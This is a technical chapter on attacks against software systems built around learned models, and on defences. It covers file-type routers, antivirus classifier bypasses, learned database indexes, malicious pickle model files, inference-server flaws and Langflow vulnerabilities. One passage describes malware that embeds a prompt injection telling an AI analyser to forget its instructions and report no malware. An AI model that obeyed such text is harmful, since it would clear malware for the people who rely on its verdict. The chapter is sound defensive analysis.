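The defence that Gmail adopted is based on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. AES scrambles data in 16-byte blocks, using repeated rounds that depend on a secret key. Gmail now applies a single round to the 1,536 bytes before passing them to the model, which was trained on data scrambled with the same key. One round leaves enough structure for the model to tell a PDF from a program. Accuracy fell markedly as the researchers added rounds, and full encryption would destroy the patterns the model needs.

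Without the key, an attacker cannot compute how changing a byte in the file will alter the model's input. The attacker can train substitute models with other keys, but a change that fools them is unlikely to work under Gmail's key. Secret byte positions offered less protection because few positions were plausible, and an attacker could narrow them down by sending test files. There are far too many possible keys to narrow down this way. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this combination of a public design and an easily replaced secret in 1975.

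The researchers tested the defence against an attacker who trained 512 substitute models. Even with ample computing power, an attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling added less than a microsecond per file.

Fifty bytes is not a safe limit. An attacker can rearrange files in most common binary formats to leave more than 1,000 free bytes near the beginning, and the defended model still made mistakes when the researchers changed many bytes at random. Someone who obtained the key and the model could attack it directly, and someone who could query Gmail often enough might succeed without either. The researchers aimed only to make the router no longer the easiest part of the system to attack.

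The key raises *r* under attack but does not change *w*, so a misrouted file still goes to the wrong scanner. An operator could raise *w* by running every plausible scanner whenever the file name, the older tools and the model indicate different file types, or when the file has no extension. This rule would have triggered extra scans of the researchers' PDF. It would use more computing time, but only on the minority of files with conflicting or missing evidence.

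### When one verdict ends the inspection

Some products let a model decide whether a file needs any further attention. Cylance, an antivirus product owned by BlackBerry, used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it could make the network classify most malicious programs as harmless by attaching text from a harmless program to them. The CERT Coordination Center publicly warned in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that even unsophisticated attackers could use this method, because the malware itself needed no rewriting.

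Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains how the firm found the weakness. The product measured about 7,000 features of each program, and many of them depended on the file's text, which is much easier to add to than, say, the program's structure. After the network scored a program, a second mechanism could override the score if the program belonged to one of a few dozen listed families. Skylight suspected that Cylance's developers had added this list in a hurry to correct earlier mistakes. Disguising malware as a listed program looked too difficult, because the comparison used thousands of features. But one entry was a computer game, and the researchers guessed correctly that later training had also biased the main network towards the game's text. They had found a flaw in the main network by studying the list meant to correct its mistakes.

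Skylight and the vendor disagreed about how often the attack worked. Skylight tested 384 malicious files and got up to 88.54% of them classified as harmless. The CERT warning gives the researchers' success rate as about 85% and the vendor's own figure, from internal tests, as 50%. CERT does not reconcile the two figures, but concludes that an attacker would need little effort in either case. That seems right, since an attacker whose first file fails can try another.

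BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied that the technique was not a universal bypass and that it defeated one of several anti-malware components in certain circumstances. However, Skylight had run modified malware on virtual machines protected by Cylance, and no other component had stopped it. Cylance released a fix within days and said it fully repaired the flaw. The fix added tampering checks to the feature-extraction code, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In September, Skylight reported that the attack still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition.

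The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published text from working and to make similar attacks harder to find. It also thought attackers could "almost certainly" still fool the model through its remaining features, but it based this on experience with image recognition and knew of no public evidence about program files. It advised vendors to keep signatures and fixed rules alongside the model, and customers to scan files at the mail server or network as well. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called Skylight irresponsible for publishing its findings without first giving the vendor a chance to repair the product.

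Malware analysts have begun to use LLMs. Their software turns a suspicious program back into readable code and gives it to the LLM, together with any text the program contains, so a malware writer can try to use that text to give the LLM instructions. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a sample, uploaded to the malware-sharing site VirusTotal in June 2025, that contained a prompt injection telling an AI analyser to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware.

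The injection failed when Check Point Research tested the sample on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both continued with the analysis. The program looked like a prototype, since it prepared resources it never used and printed the data it collected instead of sending it anywhere. Two failures of a clumsy attempt are little evidence of how a carefully written injection would fare, but the sample does show that at least one malware author had thought of the idea. Some analysts also let the LLM run commands on their computers, so a successful injection could do worse than produce a wrong verdict. A cautious design would let the LLM raise an alarm but never cancel one that another scanner had raised.

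### Flaws in the code that combines models

Cylance's override was ordinary program code that chose between two learned results. Such code can be insecure even when each model performs well. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) described attacks they had developed with full access to deployed systems serving millions of people. The vulnerabilities were often in the code that combined several models' outputs, and making the individual models more accurate did not remove them.

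Accurate models may not make a program secure, because security also depends on how the program combines their outputs. Suppose two models each miss 10% of an attacker's inputs, independently of each other. If the program blocks an input when either model flags it, 1% get through. If it blocks only when both flag it, 19% get through, which is worse than using one model alone. Halving each model's miss rate to 5% still lets almost 10% through under the second rule. A programmer might choose that rule anyway because it produces far fewer false alarms. The first rule also loses its advantage over a single model if the same inputs fool both models, since 10% then get through.

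Evtimov and colleagues also describe a failure that spreads from one model to the next. Systems often use one model to reject unsuitable inputs and another to do the main task. If the first model accepts an unsuitable input, the second still produces an output, as the insurer's classifier does when given a short-sighted patient. In the shop, one model might check that an attachment shows a kettle, and another estimate the damage and suggest a refund. If the first model accepts a picture of something else, the code that follows cannot detect that the second model's estimate is meaningless.

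Evtimov and colleagues give no figures and do not name the systems, so readers cannot tell from their account how common these flaws are. In their experience, attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component and all the model's parameters. The researchers therefore suggest that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. They also recommend using models that check one another, which works only if the code that combines their outputs handles disagreement safely. Repairing a model can be slow because other code may depend on the old model's outputs.

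### When other components absorb the error

Combining components can also protect a system from a model's mistakes. The best measurements of this protection come from driving software, where a camera model detects objects, a tracker follows them from frame to frame, a planner chooses a path and a controller steers and brakes. Many researchers had shown that stickers on a stop sign could hide it from the detection model. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked whether such stickers would make a car fail to stop.

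The team printed altered stop signs, filmed them from distances of 4 to 45 metres, and recorded how often each detector recognised them. It then reproduced those detection rates in a simulated car that combined a standard tracker with planning and control code from two well-known driving projects. The best of the five attacks hid the sign from the detector 71% of the time. None of the attacks made the car run the stop line in ten trials at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

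The difference arises because the tracker keeps a sign in memory until the detector has missed it for many frames in a row, and the attacks worked poorly at the distances where the car had to start braking. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one of the attacks, the detector still recognised the sign 90% of the time from 15 to 20 metres away, so the car registered the sign in time to stop.

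The researchers then redesigned the attacks for the complete system by focusing on the distances that matter for braking, and the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. The new attack on one detector succeeded in every run at 35 miles per hour but in only one of ten at 25. The protection also depended on settings that nobody had chosen for security. One of the original attacks caused violations in half the runs when the braking was gentler and the tracker dropped signs sooner. An older attack that used a printed T-shirt to hide pedestrians led to collisions in about 47% of runs without being redesigned.

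Much the same team later tested production cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four recent car models by popular brands. They had no access to the cars' software and developed the attacks using public detectors. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 52% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

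Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past it. Showing the sign for one second was enough, and it was still in memory a minute after the researchers had covered it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack works 90% of the time at each, independently, it hides the sign throughout with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The memory helps an attacker who displays a false sign, because the attack has to succeed only once. If it works 10% of the time at each of the ten moments, the car registers the false sign with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

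The researchers call this memory one potential reason for the low success rate, but their results suggest that it is not the only one. Every attack failed on the car without such a memory, and the only car they fooled had one. The cars' detectors may have differed too much from the public ones. The tests also took place in sunshine at five miles per hour, so they provide little evidence about bad weather or normal traffic.

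Software can tolerate accidental errors well and still be open to attack. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues introduced faults into two industrial driving systems, from NVIDIA and Baidu, in simulation. Over several weeks, 5,000 random faults caused no dangerous situation. The systems recalculated their decisions many times a second, combined several sensors and smoothed the commands sent to the wheels, and in most traffic scenes the car had room to recover. The researchers then used a statistical model of the car to search for the most dangerous faults and the moments to introduce them. In less than four hours, the search found 561 candidates, of which 460 proved dangerous. They were concentrated in 68 of 7,200 scenes. These were simulated hardware and software faults, not adversarial inputs, but an attacker who can choose when to act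 has the same advantage over random faults as the search did.

Feedback does not help if the misleading input persists. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) describes an attack on automated lane centring that used a simulated road patch 70 metres long. The controller first steered the car towards the middle of its lane to correct its starting position. Once the patch took effect, the car left the lane and hit a barrier or a truck, from all 18 starting positions. The controller had no other evidence of where the lane was. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, likewise found that projected false lane lines caused large steering errors in small cars that relied on one camera.

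Gmail's router classified each attachment once, before delivery, and no later stage checked the result. A car approaching a stop sign, by contrast, gets dozens of chances to detect it, and a single success may be enough. The rule that sent files named ".pdf" to the PDF scanner did compensate for Magika's errors, because altering a file's bytes does not change its name, but the sender controlled the name too. A mail service could get a second chance by scanning an attachment again when the recipient opens it. By then the recipient's computer has chosen the program that will read the file, so the service no longer has to guess which scanner to use.

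## Learned models inside database indexes and filters

A model can also sit deeper in a program, where its output is not visible to users or scanners. When the shop's support service looks up order 1043, the database uses an index to avoid reading every order. An index is a data structure that leads from a key, such as an order number, to the record's position. It is usually a B-tree or its variant, the B+-tree, which compares the requested key with a few stored keys at each level of the tree. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of keys, whatever their values. Adding 10% more keys makes the tree about 10% larger and hardly slows it.

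In 2018, Kraska and colleagues proposed replacing the tree in a database index with a learned model. The learned index can be smaller and faster than the tree, but its performance depends on the data.

### Predicting a record's position

Let *N* be the number of keys and *F*(*k*) the share of keys that are no larger than *k*, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution function. If the database keeps its records sorted, the record with key *k* is at position

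*p* = *N* × *F*(*k*).

A learned index stores an approximation of *F*, often made of many short line segments. It computes *p* and searches the neighbouring positions until it finds the key. If the prediction is never off by more than ε positions, the search covers at most about 2ε + 1 positions.

Because of this last search, the model's accuracy affects how long a lookup takes, not which record it returns (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, *Learned Systems Security*, 2022). Most attacks on learned indexes therefore threaten availability by slowing the database or exhausting its memory.

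Learned indexes differ in what they guarantee. The first design, the recursive model index (RMI), uses a neural network to choose one of many linear models and sets no limit on their errors. ALEX, a later design that accepts new keys while running, limits how long lookups take but not how much memory insertions can consume. The PGM-index fixes a maximum prediction error, ε, in advance and uses as many linear models as it needs to stay within it. *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) reports that the search engine Manticore Search and the database Infinity use the PGM-index or structures based on it.

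### How one key moves all the later ones

Suppose a public database has ten records with the keys 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. The line *p* = *k*/10 gives the position *p* of every key *k* exactly. An attacker then contributes a record with the key 11, which takes position 2 and shifts each key from 20 to 100 one position later. No straight line fits all eleven points. The line with the smallest maximum error is *p* = (*k* + 3)/9, which is wrong by up to 4/9 of a position.

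That error is harmless, because rounding still gives the right position. But if the attacker adds all nine keys from 11 to 19, key 20 moves to position 11 and the best line becomes *p* = *k*/5 + 3. That line predicts position 7 for key 20, which is four places too low. The program previously needed no search, but now it has to search up to four positions in either direction.

Adding a false key to a learned index changes the position of every larger key, whereas a false data point in most regression problems leaves the true points where they were. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) proved in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* that the single key that does the most damage to a line fitted by least squares always lies directly beside a legitimate key, as 11 lies beside 10. A defender who looks for isolated keys will therefore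 miss it.

### Poisoning before the index is built

*The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020) was the first study of poisoning attacks on learned indexes. In it, the attacker knows all the legitimate keys and can add up to 20% more before the program fits its models. The attack repeatedly adds the key that most increases the mean squared error. On synthetic keys, it raised the error of a recursive model index (RMI) by a factor of up to 300, and that of a single linear model inside the index by up to 3,000. On 5,300 real salaries from Miami-Dade County, it raised the index's error by a factor of 4 to 24.

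Because these are squared errors, the distance the program has to search grows only by about the square root of the increase, so a 300-fold increase means searching roughly 17 times as far. On the salary data, adding 10% more keys tripled the average distance. The team could not measure lookup times because the original index's optimised code was not public.

Studies that measured time found smaller effects. *Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (Jue, 2026) added up to 20% poisoned keys to four datasets before building ALEX indexes on them. Lookups became at most 1.03 times slower, and in some runs they became faster, which suggests most of the variation was noise. These indexes held no more than about 100,000 keys, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

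An attacker cannot push the PGM-index's prediction error above a set limit, ε, because the program that builds the index starts a new line whenever extending the current one would put a key's predicted position off by more than ε. Sato and colleagues instead chose keys that end each line early, so that the index needs more lines and memory. They set ε to 128, added 10% more keys and compared the resulting index with a B+-tree holding the same keys.

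| Real or benchmark keys | PGM-index after the attack | Growth of the PGM-index | Slowdown of its lookups | B+-tree after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User IDs from the YCSB benchmark | 1.2 MB | 120 times | 1.22 times | 15.6 MB |
| Longitudes | 1.4 MB | 6.73 times | 1.10 times | 15.6 MB |
| Amazon | 10.5 MB | 2.50 times | 1.20 times | 62.3 MB |
| Facebook | 5.9 MB | 1.46 times | 1.02 times | 15.6 MB |

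The index started at about ten kilobytes, so even after growing by a factor of 120 it was still far smaller than the B+-tree. The attack removes much of the learned index's advantage without making it worse than the B+-tree. It also requires a great deal of access, because the datasets contain 200 to 800 million keys and 10% means contributing at least 20 million records. Random extra keys did much less damage, slowing lookups by at most 1.03 times, which confirms that the attacker's choice of keys matters.

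### Crafted insertions while the index runs

Attacks on a running index can be far more efficient. Security engineers call them algorithmic-complexity attacks, because a few inputs force an algorithm into its worst case. They predate learned indexes, and Schuster and colleagues note that Crosby and Wallach described such attacks on common data structures in 2003. A B-tree resists them because its worst-case performance is close to its average.

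ALEX stores keys in nodes, each covering a range of keys, and leaves gaps for new ones. When a node becomes too slow, ALEX usually divides its range in half. The node's parent holds an array of pointers to its child nodes, and ALEX may have to double that array to make the division.

*Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes* (Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng, 2023) exploits this rule in databases that allow duplicate keys. For example, a node for the range 10 to 20 might contain a few hundred copies of the key 13. ALEX divides the range at 15 and then divides the lower half at 12.5, but the copies stay together because no division can separate identical keys. The new node is as slow as the old one, so ALEX divides it again. The pointer array keeps doubling until it reaches its maximum size, and then ALEX starts another level of the tree and continues until the memory runs out.

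Between 423 and 692 insertions exhausted the memory of every machine tested, including those with 384 GB. Adding memory would not help, because the final insertion alone triggers the whole cascade. The attacker did not need to know anything about the stored keys.

Schuster's team had earlier crashed ALEX without using duplicate keys, by inserting long runs of neighbouring keys. That attack took 14 million insertions on a machine with 16 GB of memory and was less reliable than the one using duplicates. When Yang and colleagues repeated it on one synthetic dataset, 200 million insertions used only about 5 GB.

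Yang and colleagues also considered an obvious fix, in which ALEX enlarges a slow node instead of dividing it. This stops the memory attack, but ALEX must refit the node's model each time it enlarges the node, and an attacker can force it to do so repeatedly by inserting dense clusters of keys. Throughput of this hypothetical patched version fell by a factor of up to 1,641. The published version of ALEX slowed by a factor of 2.1 to 12 on the datasets where it did not run out of memory first.

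Jue's attacks on a running ALEX slowed lookups by a factor of up to 2.8, compared with 1.03 for poisoning beforehand. By the end of the runs, attackers who could not see inside the index often did as much damage as those who could. The effect was weakest on Facebook data, where the inserted keys fell between a small share of the existing ones and so disturbed only a small part of the index.

### Filters that can give a wrong answer

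An index checks the model's prediction against the stored keys, but a filter may not, which puts the integrity of its results at risk. A Bloom filter is a compact structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set. To add an item, the program applies several hash functions to it and sets the corresponding bits in a string to 1. To test an item, it checks whether all of that item's bits are 1. The filter always returns "yes" for a member, but it sometimes also returns "yes" for a non-member because other items have set all of its bits.

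A learned Bloom filter first scores an item with a classifier. If the score reaches a threshold, the filter returns "yes". Otherwise, the program checks a smaller conventional filter, which catches the members that the classifier missed. Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi (2024), in *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters*, report that the games company Roblox used such filters to cut the cost of some production database queries by 25%.

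Let *a* be the probability that the classifier wrongly accepts an outsider, and *b* the probability that the backup filter does. The whole filter wrongly accepts an outsider with probability

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *b*.

If the classifier and the backup filter each have a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the combined rate is about 1%. But if an attacker learns which features the classifier rewards and builds items that it wrongly accepts 90% of the time, the combined rate for those items is at least 90%, no matter how accurate or secure the backup filter is.

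The harm from a false "yes" depends on how the program uses the answer. Almashaqbeh and colleagues give the example of a mail system that keeps its list of known senders in a Bloom filter. If a spammer's address produces a false "yes", the system treats the spammer as a known sender, which is a failure of integrity. This is an illustrative example, not a report of an attack on a deployed learned filter.

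With a block list, a false positive blocks an address that is not on the list. Every listed address is blocked, because the backup filter catches any that the classifier misses. A designer who dropped the backup filter to save memory would lose that guarantee, and attackers could then try to disguise listed addresses so that the classifier misses them.

The simplest fix is to treat a filter's "yes" as "probably" and look the item up in the complete list before acting. Databases such as RocksDB and LevelDB use conventional Bloom filters to avoid unnecessary reads, so a false "yes" slows the lookup but does not change the result. Crafted false positives can still slow lookups by a factor of up to eight in RocksDB and two in LevelDB.

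Where an exact lookup is too slow, a secret key can help, as it did for Gmail's file router. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (2014) proves that a filter smaller than the list can resist attackers with limited computing power only if it uses one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also describes a version based on the AES cipher that is about as fast as an unprotected filter. Almashaqbeh and colleagues extend this approach to learned filters. They add functions that depend on a secret key to a design in which the model sorts items into groups, each with its own backup filter. They prove that these filters limit an attacker's success at finding new false positives, as long as one-way functions exist. The proofs cover lists that do not change after the program builds the filter.

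### What query times reveal

A shared learned index can also leak information, because one user's data affects the speed of another user's queries. Schuster and colleagues filled a PGM-index with keys from one of two distributions and gave the attacker 100 keys of their own. With ε set to 128, the attacker's lookups averaged 158 nanoseconds for the first distribution and 124 for the second, which needed fewer levels in the index. The difference was smaller in a B-tree, where lookups averaged 112 and 99 nanoseconds. When the team rebuilt both structures between queries to reduce the effects of the processor's cache, the difference disappeared for the B-tree but remained for the PGM-index.

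This violates confidentiality even though the attacker never reads a forbidden record. However, the test was easy because the attacker only had to distinguish two very different distributions. Differences of tens of nanoseconds would also be hard to measure over a network.

The same team found a leak that an attacker can exploit by timing queries to within one second. BAO is a learned component that chooses how a database carries out a query, and it learns from recent queries. An attacker can submit a complicated query, time it to infer which plan BAO chose, and from that infer whether someone else ran the same query recently. The researchers simulated this for 167 queries. For a quarter of them, a positive result from the attacker's best rule was correct more than 90% of the time, although the rule detected only about a quarter of the actual recent runs on average.

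### Which defences help

Guaranteed error bounds stop an attacker from making each search arbitrarily long, but they do not keep the index small, which was its attraction, or hide timing differences. However, they make the damage predictable. Sato and colleagues proved that each added key adds at most one line to a PGM-index, and they devised a tighter limit that depends on the stored data. For the Amazon keys, an attacker who adds 10% more keys can multiply the number of lines by at most 4.6. An operator can compute this limit beforehand and reserve enough memory, or choose a B-tree if the limit is too high.

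Falling back to a classical structure works well for indexes because the records remain sorted without the model. The database could limit memory or search steps and build a B-tree when the learned index exceeds the limit. In ALEX, a single insertion can consume all the memory, so the database would have to enforce the limit during insertions. Rebuilding a large index takes time, and an attacker who triggers the switch deprives everyone of the faster index. For learned filters, earlier researchers suggested returning to a conventional filter after detecting an attack, but Almashaqbeh and colleagues note that nobody had measured how well this works.

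Filtering the training keys looks less promising. Kornaropoulos and colleagues considered TRIM, an existing defence that discards the data points that fit a regression worst. Removing one key changes the positions of all later keys, so TRIM would have to recalculate them repeatedly. The researchers also expect TRIM to discard many legitimate keys, because the poisoned keys sit among them in dense areas, but they did not test this. A database could limit how many records each contributor may add, but an attacker can open several accounts, and index code usually does not know which user inserted a key.

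Timing leaks need a different remedy. Making every query take equally long would hide the timing differences, but it would also remove the speed advantage that justified the model. Giving each customer a separate index removes the shared model that leaks the data, but requires more memory and maintenance. A database whose customers do not trust one another could use learned indexes only for data that all of them may read.

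## The code that loads, serves and connects models

A team that adds a learned model to a product also installs ordinary code to run it. Suppose the shop stops renting its LLM and downloads an open one to run on its own servers. A loader reads the model's file and rebuilds its parameters in memory, and numerical libraries do the matrix arithmetic. An inference server accepts requests from the support service, divides the processors among them and returns the model's output. A workflow tool connects the model to the order database and the refund function, so the tool usually stores the passwords for both.

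Each of these programs is part of the shop's trusted computing base, even if the model never gives a wrong answer. The loader and the numerical libraries run with all the permissions of the program that calls them. Much of their code is compiled C++, in which a malformed file or an unexpected matrix size can corrupt memory. The inference server receives every customer's messages. Whoever controls the workflow tool can issue refunds without touching the model. These packages are too large for anyone to inspect line by line.

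*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, points out that LLM systems inherit the threats of ordinary software. It cites a problem with ChatGPT's open-source dependencies that leaked active users' names, email addresses and payment details.

### How a model file can run a program

Developers often save models in pickle, a Python format that can store almost any Python object. Some objects need a particular function to rebuild them, so a pickle file contains instructions as well as values. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, describe how a program loads one:

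1. The machine-learning framework opens the model file, which is often a compressed archive, and finds the pickle data inside.
2. A small interpreter in Python reads the pickle instructions one at a time and keeps its intermediate results on a stack.
3. Most instructions build numbers, lists and tables, but some import a function by name from the software on the machine.
4. Another instruction calls the imported function with arguments that the file supplies.
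5. At a stop instruction, the interpreter returns the object on top of the stack as the finished model.

The format lets a file import any function, so an attacker can choose one that runs operating-system commands. The command runs with the loading program's permissions, before the model has processed any input. Other instructions can alter objects already in the program, such as a table that later code relies on. The rest of the file may still rebuild a working model, so the user notices nothing. Testing the model's accuracy does not help, because the tester has to load the file first.

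Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF hold only data in predefined fields, mainly the names, shapes and values of the model's parameters. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker cannot use one to run code, as they can with pickle. The loader is still a parser, though, and may have memory bugs. The numbers can contain a backdoor planted during training. Some publishers also distribute Python code that defines the model's structure, and a safe file format does not protect a user who runs that code.

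### How common pickle files are

*PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of openly shared models used pickle in 2023. It also cites a study in which monthly downloads from pickle repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025.

Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 newer Hugging Face repositories, all created between July 2025 and June 2026 and with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle-based files, 9,544 in total. The most popular came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month. The low share among new repositories is consistent with the rise in downloads, since people still download older models. *PickleBall* (2025) predicts that pickle will remain a risk for several years, partly because most developers use PyTorch and are familiar with how it works.

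Hugging Face's own scan had labelled 5,840 of the files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and had no result for another 685. Qin and colleagues counted all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless when they measured how often scanners raise false alarms, so that figure is not a count of malicious models. Their survey shows how many popular models use a format that can carry an attack, but does not estimate how many contain one.

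### What scanners and signatures establish

A scanner inspects a pickle file before anyone loads it. Most scanners check the names of the functions the file imports. Some flag any name on a list of dangerous functions, some flag any name missing from a list of safe ones, and some combine the lists. Qin and colleagues ran three scanners on the 685 harmless files that Hugging Face had not scanned.

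| Scanner | Method | Files it managed to scan | False alarms among those files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of dangerous functions | 69.5% | 0% |
| PickleScan | Both lists | 98.4% | 22.8% |
| Fickling | List of safe functions | 99.6% | 99.4% |

A scanner that flags only known dangers can miss new ones, but its warnings are of little use if it flags nearly every harmless file. Function names are weak evidence of an attack because legitimate models sometimes use the same functions as attackers. Scanners also have to find the pickle data inside the archive, and they may miss data that the framework will run, which is another parser differential.

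Qin and colleagues' scanner follows the interpreter's steps without carrying out the dangerous ones, then judges each imported function by how the file uses it. On 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught every attack and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless files. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 67 of the 9,544 files in the survey, few enough for people to check. But 92 attacks is a small sample, and a scanner that misses 3% of attacks would still have about a 6% chance of catching them all. Attackers can also study a published scanner before they build their files.

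Restricted loaders import only functions on an approved list, so they stop an attack even if nobody has recognised it. They also reject some legitimate models. According to Qin and colleagues, the restricted loader in *PickleBall* failed on 51 of 252 harmless models, 36 of which belonged to the YOLO family of object detectors. A user whose model will not load may switch the restriction off.

A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved exactly these bytes, so checking it reveals whether someone swapped or altered the file after the publisher signed it. The file may still be harmful if the publisher signed it without inspecting it, or if someone stole the key. A cautious team could accept only models in data-only formats from publishers whose signatures it can verify. If it needs a model that exists only in pickle format, it can convert the file once to a data-only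 format, on an isolated machine that holds no passwords.

### Inference servers that load strangers' objects

Large models often run on several machines, which have to exchange data quickly. Some developers used pickle for these messages too, so the risk it poses in files also applies to network traffic. Oligo Security, a company that sells protection for running software, found this problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. The program unpickled network messages without checking who had sent them, so anyone who could reach that connection could run code on the server.

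Oligo Security then found nearly identical code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server, and the open-source servers vLLM and SGLang. Developers had copied files from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that it came from vLLM. Copying explains why separate organisations made the same mistake, and means a repair in one project does not reach the others.

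The projects repaired the flaw in different ways. Meta and Modular replaced pickle with data-only message formats, which removes the dangerous instructions. NVIDIA added a message authentication code, a short value that only someone with a secret key can compute, which lets the server reject messages from anyone else. This protects the connection until an attacker obtains the key or takes over a machine that has it. vLLM switched its default to a newer engine that doesn't have the flaw. When Oligo Security published its account, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable.

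The company also found thousands of connections of this type open to the internet. It identified some as production inference servers but did not report how many used pickle, so the figure is not a count of vulnerable servers. Among other measures, it recommends accepting connections only on the private network, which would protect a server before its owner learns of a flaw.

### A file-write flaw in Langflow

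Langflow is an open-source workflow tool, now owned by IBM, in which users build LLM applications by connecting blocks on a screen. In March 2026, two advisories described what appears to be the same flaw, listed as CVE-2026-33309 and CVE-2026-5027, in the function that receives uploaded files. According to Tenable, the security company that published one of the advisories, the function did not sanitize the names of uploaded files, so an attacker could write a file anywhere on the server.

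Langflow normally saves an uploaded file in the user's own folder. But a file name can include symbols that mean "go up one folder", and a program that joins the folder and the name without checking the name will save the file outside that folder. Security engineers call this path traversal.

The other advisory appeared on GitHub, and GCVE's *GHSA-G2J9-7RJ2-GM6C* (2026) reproduces it in full. It traces the flaw to two layers of the program. Langflow checked file names only in the web address, but an upload carries its file name in another part of the request, and Langflow passed that name on unchanged. The storage code then joined the name to the folder path without confirming that the result was still inside the folder. An attacker could use this to overwrite system files or add a malicious Python component, and take control of the server.

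The advisory recommends removing folder symbols from the name and having the storage code check the final location. The check is more valuable because it covers every path to the disk, including any that programmers add later. It applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. An earlier patch for a related flaw had left the storage code without such a check.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-33309* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.9 out of 10, assuming that the attacker has an ordinary account. On a public server with the default settings, an attacker did not need one. Automatic login was on by default and made every visitor to the visual editor a superuser, according to the version 1.9 edition of Langflow's *API keys and authentication*. Caitlin Condon of the security firm VulnCheck explained that one request without a password was enough to obtain a valid session (The Hacker News,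 2026).

Tenable tried to contact the maintainers three times in January and February, according to The Hacker News, before it published on 27 March. The GitHub advisory, which included demonstration code, had appeared on 19 March. The repaired version, 1.9.0, came out on 15 April, almost four weeks after the advisory. About 7,000 Langflow servers were reachable from the internet at the time of the June news report, including some that had already been updated.

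*Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) describes decoy servers on which VulnCheck ran real, vulnerable copies of Langflow. An attacker entered one through the file-write flaw about eight days after VulnCheck set it up, installed remote-access software, and later ran a program that collected the server's stored credentials. Workflow tools make good targets because they often hold keys to many other systems.

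Before 2026, VulnCheck knew of one Langflow flaw that attackers had exploited, and by August 2026 it had added eleven more. The security firm Sysdig recorded attacks on one of the eleven about 20 hours after the flaw's advisory appeared. The US cybersecurity agency CISA classified that flaw as both code injection and missing authentication, according to GCVE (2026). In August, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026) warned that another of the eleven gave strangers control of default installations of versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. A team that had promptly installed version 1.9.0 in April was therefore still exposed to that flaw.

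Langflow's developers have since changed the default. The current edition of Langflow's *API keys and authentication* states that official packages turn automatic login off and will not start without a password. Operators who upgrade still have to check for old configuration files that explicitly turn automatic login on, because these override the new default. They also have to check for sessions and keys that the server has already issued, because turning automatic login off does not cancel them.

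### What 295 advisories have in common

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) covers 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned LLM-related terms. An advisory is a public notice of a flaw in a software package, and it usually includes a code from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the mistakes that make software vulnerable. The ten most frequent codes were all for familiar mistakes.

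| Weakness | Occurrences in the 295 advisories |
|---|---|
| Code injection (input becomes part of a program) | 24 |
| Unsafe deserialization (as with pickle) | 22 |
| Command injection, general category | 22 |
| Command injection into the operating system | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (input becomes a script in a web page) | 19 |
| Path traversal | 18 |
| Text-matching patterns that can take extremely long to run | 14 |
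| Allocating resources without a limit | 12 |
| Uncontrolled use of resources | 11 |
| SQL injection | 11 |

About two thirds of the advisories had high or critical severity, and about a fifth had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

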